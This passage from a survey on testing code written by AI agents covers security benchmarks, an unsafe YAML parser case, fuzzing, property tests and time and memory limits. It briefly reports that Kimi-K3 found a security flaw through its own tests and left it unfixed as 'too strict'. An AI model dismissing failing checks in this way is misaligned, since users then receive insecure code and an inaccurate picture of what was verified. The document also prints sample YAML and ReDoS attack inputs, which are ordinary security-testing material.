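| Model | Works and is secure, without the reminder | With the reminder | Works, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | 87.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | 91.8% |
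| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | 70.4% |

Three of the four models gained between 15.6 and 21.5 percentage points, with almost no loss of function. Because the sentence doesn't name a weakness or supply a test, the models evidently already knew how to write secure code for those extra tasks but hadn't applied that knowledge. Adding such a sentence is probably worthwhile for anyone who uses a code agent.

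Even with it, every model failed to write working, secure code on more than half of the tasks. For the three models that improved, the rates for deserialisation, path handling and memory safety rose to about 50%, while those for information exposure and server-side request forgery stayed near the bottom.

### An unsafe YAML parser

Kimi-K3's attempt at one of the Java tasks is a good example of an agent that tests its work carefully and misses the flaw anyway. The task was to rewrite the part of a configuration platform that exports settings as a ZIP archive of YAML files and imports them again. YAML is a text format with lines such as `timeout: 30`. It also has tags, which ask the parser to create a particular kind of object. A user could upload a file with this line:

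```yaml
timeout: !!java.io.FileWriter ["/tmp/marker"]
```

A parser that acts on the tag creates a Java `FileWriter`, which creates the file `/tmp/marker` on the server. This happens during parsing, before the importer inspects the value.

The task description required each file to be "parsed as YAML into a mapping" and left the choice of parser settings to the agent. Kimi-K3 used the library's default, which obeys such tags:

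```java
new Yaml().load(text)
```

The agent was otherwise diligent. It read eleven other files for context, wrote a 207-line class, and found a way to compile the project without a network. It then wrote its own test program with 27 checks, which revealed that the importer reported success after reading a corrupt archive that yielded no settings. The agent fixed this bug and extended the program to 33 checks, all of which passed.

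The code also passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but it failed all four attack tests. Three of the attacks created a file on the server, and the fourth made the server contact a machine the testers controlled.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol avoided the flaw by giving the parser a `SafeConstructor`, which rejects such tags. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 made the same choice as Kimi-K3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's file didn't compile.

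Kimi-K3 tested the code on a damaged archive but never on a malicious one. A 34th check using the YAML line above would have exposed the flaw in seconds.

### SusVibes, SecureVibeBench and BaxBench

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 feature requests for Python projects. It covers 79 types of weakness, compared with 24 in LSCBench. The projects' developers often add a test when they fix a vulnerability, and SusVibes uses those tests to attack the agent's code.

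Hidden attack tests can be too closely tied to one particular fix, so Zhao and colleagues reviewed theirs by hand and rewrote some. The problem is clearest with timing flaws. In one Django task, an agent wrote a password check that returns immediately if an account has no usable password, and the difference in response time lets an attacker find out which usernames exist. That difference is hard to measure reliably. Wu and colleagues found a Django test in SusVibes that instead checks for a call to a protective helper function, which gives consistent results but could reject code that solves the problem another way.

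The best agent in the original experiments, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, produced working code for 57.0% of tasks and working, secure code for 11.8%. Agents have improved since then. Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for code, runs an extended version of the benchmark called the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. On it, the coding tool Cursor scored 84.9% on function with either GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, but 24.0% of solutions were also secure with GPT-5.5, about twice the 11.2% with Claude Opus 4.6.

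Haynes (2026) reports in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 87.2% on function and 37.4% on function and security together by September 2026. Haynes points out that a team still has to read every patch to find the secure ones. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored about the same on security (36.9%) but lower on function (64.8%), according to Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. The functional score may be lower partly because Endor Labs removed 63 solutions in which the model had recalled the project's real fix from its training data.

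Memory can also hurt an agent's score. Wu and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. Scores on public projects therefore reflect both skill and recall, and recall could raise or lower them.

*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to put agents in the position of the programmer who first introduced the flaw. SusVibes starts from the version just before the fix, which may be years after the flaw appeared. Chen and colleagues instead searched each project's history for the change that introduced the flaw, and confirmed it by checking that the attack worked after that change and not before. Of 4,993 candidate vulnerabilities, 254 passed this check, and further filtering left 105 tasks in C and C++.

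An agent may avoid the flaw that a replayed attack targets but add a new one, so SecureVibeBench also scans each solution with a static analyser and sets aside any that trigger new warnings. The researchers checked a sample of the flagged code by hand and found about half of it harmless, so the scan is only a rough guide. The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced working code for 46.7% of tasks. For 23.8% of all tasks, its working code also resisted the attack and triggered no new warning.

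BaxBench works differently, because its tasks don't come from past vulnerabilities. An agent or model builds a small web application from scratch, and the benchmark attacks it with exploits that experts wrote. There are 28 applications, each in 14 combinations of language and framework. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, lists the published results for Claude Opus 4.5:

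| Prompt | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 86.2% | 56.1% |
| General reminder to follow good security practice | 84.7% | 66.1% |
| List of the exact weaknesses that the tests check | 80.9% | 68.6% |

These scores are far higher than those on LSCBench, even though Claude Opus 4.5 is an older model. The difference probably comes from the tasks. A small new application contains no old code to imitate, and BaxBench checks only 13 types of weakness, with one to four attack tests per application.

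On BaxBench, naming the exact weaknesses improved security only slightly more than a general reminder did, and it reduced functional correctness more. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern on SusVibes, where the standard prompt already included a general reminder. Telling Claude Sonnet 4 which type of weakness to avoid raised its share of secure solutions only from 11.8% to 15.1% and lowered its functional score from 57.0% to 55.4%.

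### What attack tests can settle

Running code can reveal security flaws. All the attack tests in these benchmarks run the agent's code, and they revealed thousands of flaws. The agents' own tests missed these flaws because they didn't include the attacks.

If that is right, agents should do better when their feedback includes attack results. *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026) tested this on web applications written by language models. A model looked for vulnerabilities and repaired them, and then attack and functional tests checked the result. When the model repaired one file at a time, several rounds produced more code that was both working and secure than a single round did. The benefit was uneven for whole projects.

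An agent also has to act on its test results. Wu and colleagues' security experts read 20 failed attempts per model and found that Kimi-K3 sometimes discovered a security problem through its own tests but decided not to fix it, on the grounds that "the test is too strict".

Passing an attack test is much weaker evidence than failing one. Suppose an agent learns about the first YAML attack and adds a filter that rejects any file containing `!!`. The line above no longer gets through. But YAML has a longer way to write the same tag, without the double exclamation mark:

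```yaml
timeout: !<tag:yaml.org,2002:java.io.FileWriter> ["/tmp/marker"]
```

This line passes the filter and creates the file. LSCBench happens to include an attack in the longer form, so it would catch the mistake. The filtered code would pass a suite with only the short form and be counted as secure. `SafeConstructor` is a better fix because it never creates these objects, however the tag is spelled. A reader can confirm this in the library's code without thinking of every spelling.

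The tests can also give the wrong result after running the code. DualGauge, another benchmark that Farinha used, has a language model judge the results. One of its tasks asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and an attack test requests the 10¹⁵th number to check whether the function limits its input. One solution had no limit and ran until the harness killed it after 60 seconds, but the judge passed it. In two other tasks, the code never ran as intended, and the judge passed every security test after reading the source code.

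### Policies that nobody stated

Some flaws are hard to test for because the agent can't recognise a wrong result even if it thinks of running the right input. A memory error is easy to recognise when it crashes the program, as it often does, because a crash is bad in almost any application. A settings file that creates other files on the server is nearly as easy to recognise. The weaknesses at the bottom of the LSCBench table are harder, because the same behaviour can be correct in one application and a serious leak in another.

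One of the information exposure tasks comes from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. The agent had to write a nine-line structure that holds a signing key and its password. According to the task description, this section of the settings appears in the tool's diagnostic output and in its reports, which users often publish. The description did not specify how each field should appear there. GLM-5.3 read the neighbouring structures, which print all their fields, and wrote its own the same way. The code passed all 11 functional tests, but the password appeared in the reports. The developers fixed this by marking both fields so that the program reads them but never prints them.

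All six models made the same mistake on this task. Claude Fable 5 even ran the finished program, saw the new section in the reports, and listed this as a sign that the feature worked. The output showed the leak, but the agent had no oracle that would have flagged it, so more runs would have produced the same output and the same conclusion.

A server-side request forgery task from the model-serving program LocalAI has the same problem. The server fetches files from addresses that users supply, and those addresses may point to the server's own disk. All six models wrote code that reads any file on the disk, including the system's list of user accounts. The fix allows only files inside the models folder. The description doesn't mention that limit, and the function that reads the files cannot determine which ones a client should be allowed to see.

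LSCBench can test for these policies only because the projects' developers chose them when they fixed the flaws. An agent writing new software has no such fix to consult. More feedback can't remove this kind of ambiguity, which is the term Δ in Menet and colleagues' bound.

It seems fair to mark an agent down for printing a password even if nobody told it not to, since any experienced programmer would hesitate to do so. It's less clear for LocalAI, where reading local files was part of the requested feature and someone had to decide how much access to allow. An agent unsure about such a choice could ask the user, but the benchmark ran with no human to answer.

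A policy is much easier to test once somebody states it. If the rule is that the password must never appear in any output, a test can set the password to an unusual string, run the program in every output mode and search the output for that string. A single run can expose a leak. A clean search doesn't rule out indirect leaks, such as differences in timing. Finding those requires comparing runs, as testing for noninterference does.

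Farinha tried giving the model the policies before it wrote any code. For each task, a tool selected security requirements from a manual that Farinha had written. On 59 DualGauge tasks, the share of solutions that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. On 28 BaxBench applications, the share of working solutions that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86%, though that comparison is too small to be conclusive.

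The share of solutions that both worked and were secure didn't improve significantly on either benchmark, mostly because the stricter code failed functional tests. Some of these failures were due to faults in the tests. For example, one application required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test tried to register a user with the password `pass1`. The list of requirements also had gaps. For one application, the tool supplied 41 requirements, but none covered regular expressions that take extremely long on certain inputs, and the finished application failed the attack that used one.

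## Fuzzing and property-based testing of generated code

Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks for its settings importer and still missed the malicious YAML file, because it had to choose every input itself. In fuzzing and property-based testing, a program generates the inputs and can try thousands or millions of them. Nobody can write the expected output for a million inputs, so both techniques need another way to recognise a failure.

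### Coverage-guided fuzzing

The simplest fuzzer feeds random bytes to a program and waits for a crash or a hang. It often tests little of the program because random bytes rarely form valid input. A ZIP archive, for example, starts with four fixed bytes, and four random bytes match them about once in 4.3 billion tries.

Coverage-guided fuzzers, such as the open-source AFL++, also record which branches of the code each input reaches. Vikram and Padhye (2026), in *Fuzzing with Agents?*, describe the cycle:

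1. The fuzzer picks a seed, which is an input from its pool of saved inputs.
2. It mutates the seed, for instance by flipping a bit or inserting a block of bytes.
3. It runs the program on the result and records the branches taken.
4. If the run reached a branch that no saved input had reached, the fuzzer adds the new input to the pool. Otherwise it discards the input.

If a program checks the four ZIP bytes one after another, the fuzzer can find them one at a time. An input with the right first byte passes the first check and reaches new code, so the fuzzer saves it and mutates it further. If each mutation sets one of the four bytes to a random value, finding all four takes about 4,000 tries.

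Compilers are hard to fuzz because random changes to a source file mostly produce syntax errors, so the fuzzer rarely gets past the parser. Developers therefore write generators, which are programs that build valid inputs. Vikram and Padhye had a Claude-based agent write generators for seven Java libraries. The agent's generators reached more branches than human-written ones on six of the seven, although only four of the differences were statistically significant. Adding coverage guidance to the agent's generators typically increased coverage by less than 3%.

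### Harnesses and memory-error detectors

A fuzzer produces bytes, so a function that takes other kinds of arguments needs a harness, a short piece of code that turns the bytes into arguments and calls the function. This one would do for the faulty `boxes` function:

```python
def harness(data):
    n = int.from_bytes(data[:2], "big")
    boxes(n)
```

Two bytes encode a number from 0 to 65,535. Half of these numbers are odd, so a fuzzer with a time limit would probably report a hang within a few runs, even if nobody had thought of testing n = 7. But a harness also restricts what a fuzzer can find. This one never produces negative numbers, so the fuzzer would miss that the faulty function hangs on all of them too.

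Some faults cause no crash. A C program that reads one item past the end of an array often gets whatever value is there and keeps running. Memory-error detectors such as AddressSanitizer add checks to memory accesses and stop the program at the first invalid access, which the fuzzer then records as a crash.

In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and its subagents write new C versions of ten Linux utilities, including `make`, `grep` and `less`, from the manuals. The agents had to keep working until a full test suite passed. The researchers then fuzzed these programs and the latest human-written versions in the same way, and found 19 distinct failures in the human-written programs and 5 in the agents'.

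The agents' code had fewer memory errors but was more prone to hangs, such as infinite loops. Five failures are too few to establish a pattern, but the tests the agents used to judge success missed all five. The low total also reflects a careful, human-supervised process. Shafique and colleagues found that quality depended heavily on the instructions and the supervisor's responses, so code from a quick request might do worse.

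### A round-trip property

A fuzzer that looks only for crashes and hangs misses most wrong results. Property-based testing also checks the results against a property, which is a rule the tester states that must hold for every valid input. A generator supplies inputs, and the test checks the rule on each one.

Suppose an agent writes these functions to save a list of labels as one line of text and read it back:

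```python
def encode(items):
    return ",".join(items)

def decode(text):
    return text.split(",")
```

An example-based test with `["red", "blue"]` passes. A natural property is that decoding an encoded list returns the original list. In Hypothesis, a property-based testing library for Python, the test looks like this:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.text()))
def test_round_trip(items):
    assert decode(encode(items)) == items
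```

The original list serves as the oracle, so the test contains no expected output. Hypothesis draws 100 lists by default, almost certainly including the empty one. `encode([])` returns an empty string, which `decode` turns into `[""]`, a list with one empty label, so the test fails. If a long list fails, Hypothesis also shrinks it by looking for a shorter list that still fails, which makes the bug easier to understand.

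Another bug in the code splits labels that contain a comma, so the list `["a,b"]` comes back as `["a", "b"]`. `st.text()` can draw from more than a million characters, so 100 lists might not include a comma. `st.text("ab,")`, which draws only from those three characters, would expose the bug almost immediately. But the tester has to suspect that commas matter, which requires some of the same foresight as writing an example.

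A property can also be too weak. If both functions returned their argument unchanged, the round-trip test would pass even though the code never converted anything to text.

### Agents that write property tests

Finding good properties takes time and knowledge of the code, which is one reason most developers don't use property-based testing. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, gave the job to Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.1. Their agent, Agentic-PBT, reads a module's code and documentation, looks for properties the code is supposed to have, and writes and runs Hypothesis tests for them. If a test fails, the agent decides whether the code or the test is wrong.

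The agent tested 933 modules from 100 popular Python packages and produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged 28 (56%) valid and 16 (32%) worth reporting to the maintainers. One bug was in a NumPy function that should never return a negative number but sometimes did because of rounding errors. The maintainers merged a fix.

Maaz and colleagues estimate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug. This may be too low, because they drew the 50 reports from the 80% that a model had ranked highest. If all the other reports were false alarms, the cost would be about $12.40, which is still cheap.

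The agent raised some false alarms because it misunderstood what the developers wanted. For example, it reported that the `LookupDict` class did not behave like a dictionary, but the class's maintainer had already explained that it wasn't meant to.

A study of real packages can't show how many bugs an agent missed. For that, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, inserted 365 bugs into 40 Python libraries, spread over 100 problems. Each bug contradicts the documentation but passes the library's own tests. It counts as found if one of the agent's tests fails with the bug present and passes once the researchers remove it. These are five of the nine models tested:

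| Model | Bugs found with an open-ended prompt | Bugs found when told to write property tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% |

With the open-ended prompt, the agents wrote only example-based tests. Claude Opus 4.8 usually stopped after exposing one bug, so its large gain mostly reflects more thorough testing. It reached about 81% when told to use Hypothesis and cover the whole specification, without advice on which properties to look for. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already thorough and gained only 6.7 percentage points, while Grok 4.1 Fast did worse with property tests.

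Many of the misses came from the input generators. In a sample of property tests that missed a bug, 31% discarded the inputs that would have triggered it, and another 31% generated inputs from too narrow a range.

Jing and colleagues chose only bugs that property tests can expose without files, networks or clocks, so the best score, 83.4%, isn't the share of ordinary bugs that such tests catch. But they also made the benchmark harder by dropping or redesigning problems that two reference models had both solved completely.

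### Ten programs in five domains

Those studies covered only Python libraries. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, ran Agentic-PBT with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including the compilers GCC and Clang, the database PostgreSQL and the machine-learning library PyTorch. They reported 180 bugs, of which maintainers have confirmed 109 and rejected 3. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs. The other 65 were new, and each program had at least one of them.

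Only 24 of the 180 bugs were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The other 156 were wrong results, which a fuzzer that detects only crashes and hangs would miss. For example, a text-replacement function in the database ArangoDB returned null instead of an empty string when its input was empty.

Of the agent's tests, 78% checked a property stated in the documentation, and about 41% compared the output with another run or another implementation. For example, if a scheduler's manual lists `@weekly` and `0 0 * * 0` as equivalent, a test can check that both produce the same timetable.

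Naziri and colleagues also compared the agent's property tests with specialised fuzzers over 12 hours. On GCC, Clang and PostgreSQL, the tests reached 73% to 85% as many branches as the best fuzzer. This comparison favours the fuzzers, since the tests targeted only 30 features per program. On PyTorch, where all the tools targeted the same 50 functions, the tests reached more branches than either fuzzer.

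On the two compilers, the fuzzer MetaMut found 23 crashes and the agent's tests found 4, with none in common. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining the two, with a fuzzer supplying the inputs and a language model supplying the properties.

False alarms remain a problem. Of 30 test failures examined from one run, only 9 revealed real faults. An agent that treated every failing property as a bug could easily break correct code.

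### Properties that the output does not reveal

Some documented rules are hard to test because the output looks the same whether or not the program follows them. The job scheduler cronie, for example, reads a file in which some lines set variables and others define jobs. Its manual explains how to tell them apart, but cronie doesn't print how it interpreted each line.

One of the agent's tests got around this. Cronie accepts at most 1,000 variable settings, so the test wrote a file with 1,000 settings followed by the line in question. Cronie reported an error if it read that line as another setting and accepted the file if it read the line as a job. Writing this test required knowledge of a limit unrelated to the rule being tested.

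Naziri and colleagues suggest adding probes that expose a program's internal decisions, though they haven't tried this. An agent could easily add them to code it is writing, for example as a function that returns "setting" or "job" for a given line. Without a change like this, running more inputs wouldn't help. Memory-error detectors similarly make hidden faults visible.

### When a campaign stops finding bugs

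After a week of fuzzing without a crash, the program may be sound or the fuzzer may be stuck. *STADS* estimates the remaining risk with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen yet. Here a "species" can be a path through the program. If *f₁* paths have each come up exactly once in *n* inputs, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about

*U* ≈ *f₁* / *n*

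Suppose a fuzzer has tried 10 million inputs and 20 paths have come up exactly once. The chance that the next input reaches a new path is then about 1 in 500,000. The reasoning is that if many paths have come up only once, there are probably others that haven't come up yet.

According to *Assurances in Software Testing*, if no input has exposed an error, the estimated chance that the next input reveals a new species is also an upper bound on the chance that it exposes an error. An input that exposed an error would count as a new species, so finding one can't be more likely than finding a new species of any kind. This bound is looser than 3/*n* in this example, but the estimate also shows how much new behaviour the fuzzer is still finding. In one campaign in STADS, the estimate had fallen to about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours. At 1,000 runs a second, that would mean a new path roughly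 every 14 hours.

The estimate applies only to inputs from the same fuzzer, run through the same harness. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) shows how much a change of inputs can matter. Claude wrote the compiler, guided by a small set of benchmark programs. When Rinard tested the compiler's assembly output on 8,200 random programs, 82% exposed a defect. After five repairs, the next 4,600 programs passed.

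The compiler's optimiser took longer. Rinard tested it in 30-minute rounds, looking for cases where a built-in checker rejected an optimisation. Rounds five to seven found nothing new, but the eighth found another problem. After an agent repaired it, eight more rounds, covering roughly 2,400 programs, found nothing. Rinard then switched to a second generator, which shuffled the variables in the programs, and found one more problem.

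Coverage can also make testing look more complete than it is. The C version of the repaired `boxes` loop hangs only when n is 4,294,967,295, yet every positive n exercises the same branches. Many generators, including Rinard's, deliberately try extreme values and could catch this hang, but they would probably miss one at an arbitrary value such as 3,141,592,653.

Fuzzing cannot confirm that a program never crashes or always stops unless it covers every case. An ordinary fuzzer also varies only the input and leaves how threads interleave to the operating system. A property test can generate inputs for a timing-leak check that compares two runs with different secrets, but a pass covers only the secrets it tried.

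### Fuzzing inside the agent's loop

Several systems use generated inputs while an agent is still working. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to choose among 18 attempts at the same task. The method fuzzes one attempt for a minute to collect inputs, runs all the attempts on those inputs, and picks one from the largest group that behaves alike. It needs no expected outputs, and it raised success rates by 0.5 to 13.5 percentage points. It fails if most of the attempts share a mistake.

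Generated inputs can also guide repairs. In *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025), one agent tests the code's properties and gives a simple failing case to another agent, which fixes the code. *SAFuzz* (2026) adapts fuzzing to algorithmic code written by language models, and *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) uses agents to look for new bugs that resemble old ones.

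*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, in which a model writes attack inputs but no expected results. The system runs the attacks in a sandbox and checks for crashes, memory errors and 21 other signs of a successful attack. In the repair experiments below, the model that wrote the attacks also judged unclear cases.

Over five rounds of repair with GPT-5.4-mini, FALCON raised the share of programs that worked and resisted hidden attacks from 61.3% to 86.6%. When the attacking model instead wrote complete tests with expected outputs, the share of programs that passed its tests rose by 11.8 points, but the share that passed the hidden tests fell by 1.7 points. The model's expected outputs were evidently a poor guide to security. FALCON's gains were smaller on whole projects, where it raised GPT-5.4's rate of secure solutions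 on SusVibes from 20.3% to 25.3%.

Fuzzing can also supply a training reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* describes systems that reward a fuzzer's input generator for finding failures and reaching new code. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, instead trained small code-writing models on short Python tasks, rewarding them with either the original three or so tests per task or about 105 automatically generated ones. In the main experiment, the original tests inflated the reward by about 8 percentage points by accepting wrong programs. The larger suite removed this inflation, but the models trained on the two suites ended only 0.2 points apart on new tasks. Larger models or longer training might give a different result.

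Le and colleagues got a bigger effect with FALCON as a reward. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it wrote working, secure code 68.7% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a reward based on static analysis and 54.5% for one based on a learned judge. FALCON withholds the security reward only if an attack demonstrably succeeds. This avoids penalizing correct code by mistake, but a program whose flaw the attacks miss earns the same security reward as a program without one.

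## Measuring and bounding time and memory

A run that stays within its time and memory limits shows only how much one input used on one machine. Most people want a broader guarantee, such as "every request takes under a second" or "the service never uses more than 4 GB". These are safety properties (unlike a limit on average response time, which is a hyperproperty), so a single run can refute them. But the inputs that need the most time or memory are often much larger than the ones in a test, or have an unusual structure that nobody thought to try.

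### A quadratic routine

An agent asked to remove duplicates from a list might write this:

```python
def unique(items):
    seen = []
    for item in items:
        if item not in seen:
            seen.append(item)
    return seen
```

The expression `item not in seen` compares the item with the entries of `seen` one at a time until it finds a match. If all the items are different, the second item needs one comparison, the third needs two, and so on, so a list of 1,000 items needs 499,500 comparisons. Suppose that takes 10 ms, which is too little to notice in a test. A million items need about a million times as many comparisons, so they would take about 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours.

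A large test can miss the problem too. If the list contains a million copies of the same item, `seen` never has more than one entry, and the function finishes in a fraction of a second.

An agent can check for this kind of growth by doubling the input. With 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 different items, the function would take about 10, 40 and 160 ms, quadrupling each time, which suggests quadratic growth. The agent could then store the entries in a Python set, where a lookup usually takes about the same time however many entries there are. The test is quick and worth running, but it covers only the kind of input the agent chose.

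### Regular expressions that double their work

Some inputs make a program run slowly even though they are short. Programs often check what a user typed with a regular expression, which is a pattern that describes a set of strings. The pattern `^(a+)+$` matches any string made up only of the letter "a". It treats the string as one or more groups of one or more letters, so "aaa" matches in four ways: as one group of three, as two and one, as one and two, or as three groups of one.

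A string of *n* letters can be divided into groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, because each of its *n* − 1 gaps may or may not separate two groups. If the string is valid, the first way works and the check ends at once. If the string ends in "!", every way fails. Many regular-expression engines backtrack, trying one way after another, so they reject the string only after trying all of them, and each additional letter doubles the work.

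*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) measured this effect for the search feature of a generated web application, using a run of "a"s followed by "!":

| Number of "a"s | Time to reject the string |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 ms |
| 15 | 0.24 ms |
| 20 | 6.5 ms |
| 25 | 208 ms |
| 30 | 6.7 seconds |

A test that checks that "aaa!" is rejected passes instantly, but from 20 letters onwards, every five more letters multiply the time by about 32 (2⁵). At that rate, 40 letters would take nearly two hours and 50 would take about 81 days.

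An attacker can use such a string to tie up a server, which is known as regular-expression denial of service, or ReDoS. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) ran four ReDoS detection tools on the regular expressions in code written by ChatGPT, and the tools flagged about a third of them. This is probably an overcount, because a slow pattern does no harm if it never handles untrusted input, if the engine doesn't backtrack, or if a timeout limits the match. Only two of the English-language conversations mentioned ReDoS, neither in connection with writing secure code.

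Established libraries have the same problem. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a case in ua-parser-js, which has about 46.5 million weekly downloads and identifies a visitor's browser and device from web request headers. The library limits the length of the usual header but not of a newer one that can contain the device model, so a long, crafted model name makes the match extremely slow. OpenAI's Codex found this flaw by tracing the header through the code, looking for a length limit, and running a malicious input to confirm the slowdown. An agent can therefore find such an input by running code, provided it first reads the pattern and deliberately tries to make matching slow. Specialised tools such as *PUFFERDOS* (2026) generate attack strings automatically.

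### Slow memory leaks

A program leaks memory if it keeps data it will never use again. Suppose a web service stores the result of each request in a dictionary, in case the same request comes back, and never deletes anything. Each entry takes 1 KB. A test suite that sends 500 requests leaks half a megabyte, which is too little to notice, and the operating system takes back all the memory when the test process ends. In real use, at 10 requests a second, the service accumulates 864 MB a day and fills a 4 GB server in less than five days.

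Leak detectors help with some of these faults, typically by looking for memory that the program hasn't released but no longer references. They would miss this leak because the dictionary still refers to every entry, and no tool can determine from one run that nobody will request those entries again.

A better test would send 100,000 different requests and record memory use after every 10,000. Memory often rises at first for harmless reasons, such as loading libraries, but a steady increase of 10 MB between readings would reveal the leak. But if the service leaks only when a customer cancels an order, the test must include cancellations.

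Fast memory growth is easier to catch than slow growth. *PromptResponse* (2026) ran generated solutions to short Python problems. Most finished their tests in a fraction of a second, but one kept enlarging its lists exponentially and ran out of memory after 31 minutes.

### Agents' programs under time and memory limits

Agents' programs often break resource limits when a benchmark enforces them. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents on 20 programming projects, mostly in C++, from an online judge used to teach computer science. The judge runs each submission against a hidden test suite with time and memory limits set for that project, such as 10 seconds and 64 MiB for the bookstore project. It also returns a reason for each failure, so an agent can revise and resubmit its program between 2 and 18 times, depending on the project.

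| Result | Submissions, out of 1,768 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 484 | 27.4% |
| Wrong answer | 740 | 41.9% |
| Over the time limit | 246 | 13.9% |
| Memory leak | 62 | 3.5% |
| Over the memory limit | 24 | 1.4% |
| Other errors | 212 | 12.0% |

Each submission has only one result, so some programs marked wrong may also have been slow or leaked memory. Some programs that ran out of time may also have been wrong, as Zheng and colleagues found when they reran slow programs with a longer limit. The agents used models from 2025, and current ones probably do better.

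Many of the slow programs repeated work unnecessarily. In a project that manages a programming contest's scoreboard, agents re-sorted all the teams each time one team's result changed. Moving only that team to its new place would reduce the work by a factor roughly equal to the number of teams. A test with five teams would be too small to show a noticeable difference.

Most of the leaks came from errors that interrupted a program before it released its memory. In 25 cases from a project to build a BASIC interpreter, the program reserved memory for two parts of an expression and then tried to read some text as a number. If the text wasn't a number, C++ raised an exception, which skipped the lines that release the memory. C++ has standard ways to release memory automatically when an exception occurs, but the agents tended to write code that released it manually.

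*SAFuzz* looks for slow programs by generating demanding inputs. It tests 1,152 programs that a model wrote from 96 algorithm problems, with one program for each of 12 wordings per problem. For each program, a language model reads the limits in the problem, such as "n is at most a million", and writes a fuzzing harness that favours difficult inputs within those limits. A timeout check reports programs that run too long. Other checks look for crashes, numbers that overflow, and different outputs from the same input.

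The researchers tested the system on half of the programs, and 336 of those had bugs. Unit tests written by a language model found 48.6% of the buggy programs, SAFuzz found 67.3%, and the two together found 79.5%. These figures cover bugs of every kind, so they don't show how much the timeout check contributed.

They are also weak evidence of how often agents write buggy code. Half of the wordings included a request for faults, such as a suggestion to use an inefficient algorithm, and 62.5% to 94.8% of the resulting programs had bugs, depending on the wording. With the ordinary wordings, 27% to 35% did. The problem collection's official tests determined which programs counted as buggy, so a finite set of well-chosen tests had already exposed all of these bugs.

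Some newer benchmarks build the distinction into their design. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), which covers data-science code, has about 27 inputs per task for checking correctness and another 12 for measuring speed. A program fails if it takes more than five seconds on any input. The reference solutions' median time on the speed inputs is about 25 ms, so a program could take nearly 200 times as long and stay within the limit. The limit alone would be a poor test of efficiency, so the benchmark also compares running times.

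### Performance claims in pull requests

Agents also propose some changes solely to save time or memory. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 such pull requests from agents with 1,130 from people, submitted up to June 2026. Agents offered some evidence for their claims in 82.3% of their pull requests, and people did so in 80.6% of theirs.

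Where there was evidence, agents relied mainly on benchmarks in 46.1% of cases, compared with 57.2% for people. Agents more often argued from the code, for example by saying that a change removes a repeated calculation. The gap in benchmark use had closed by the second quarter of 2026.

A correct argument from the code that a loop now makes *n* comparisons instead of *n*² applies to every input size, including those a benchmark didn't test. But the argument can't show whether the loop accounted for a noticeable share of the running time.

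In both groups, only about half of the pull requests with evidence gave a performance figure in their text. Storing results to avoid recalculating them usually takes more memory, but of 96 pull requests that reported a speed gain from storing or buffering data, only 17 reported that memory use went up. Peng and colleagues did not run the code, so they could not check the claims.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, timed code before and after 30 agent-written performance fixes that maintainers had merged, with 12 runs of each version at three input sizes. At the largest size, 18 fixes achieved the claimed speedup, 3 helped less than claimed, and the other 9 made no significant difference or slowed the program down. The failure rate may be lower for agents' performance fixes in general, because the researchers chose small, self-contained fixes that were easy to run, and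 the gains from such fixes vanish easily.

Input size mattered here too. Eight of the fixes made the program slower at one of the three input sizes. One of these replaced a simple scan of a list with a binary search, which was 9% slower on the 4 entries in the agent's own test but 4.8 times faster on 600.

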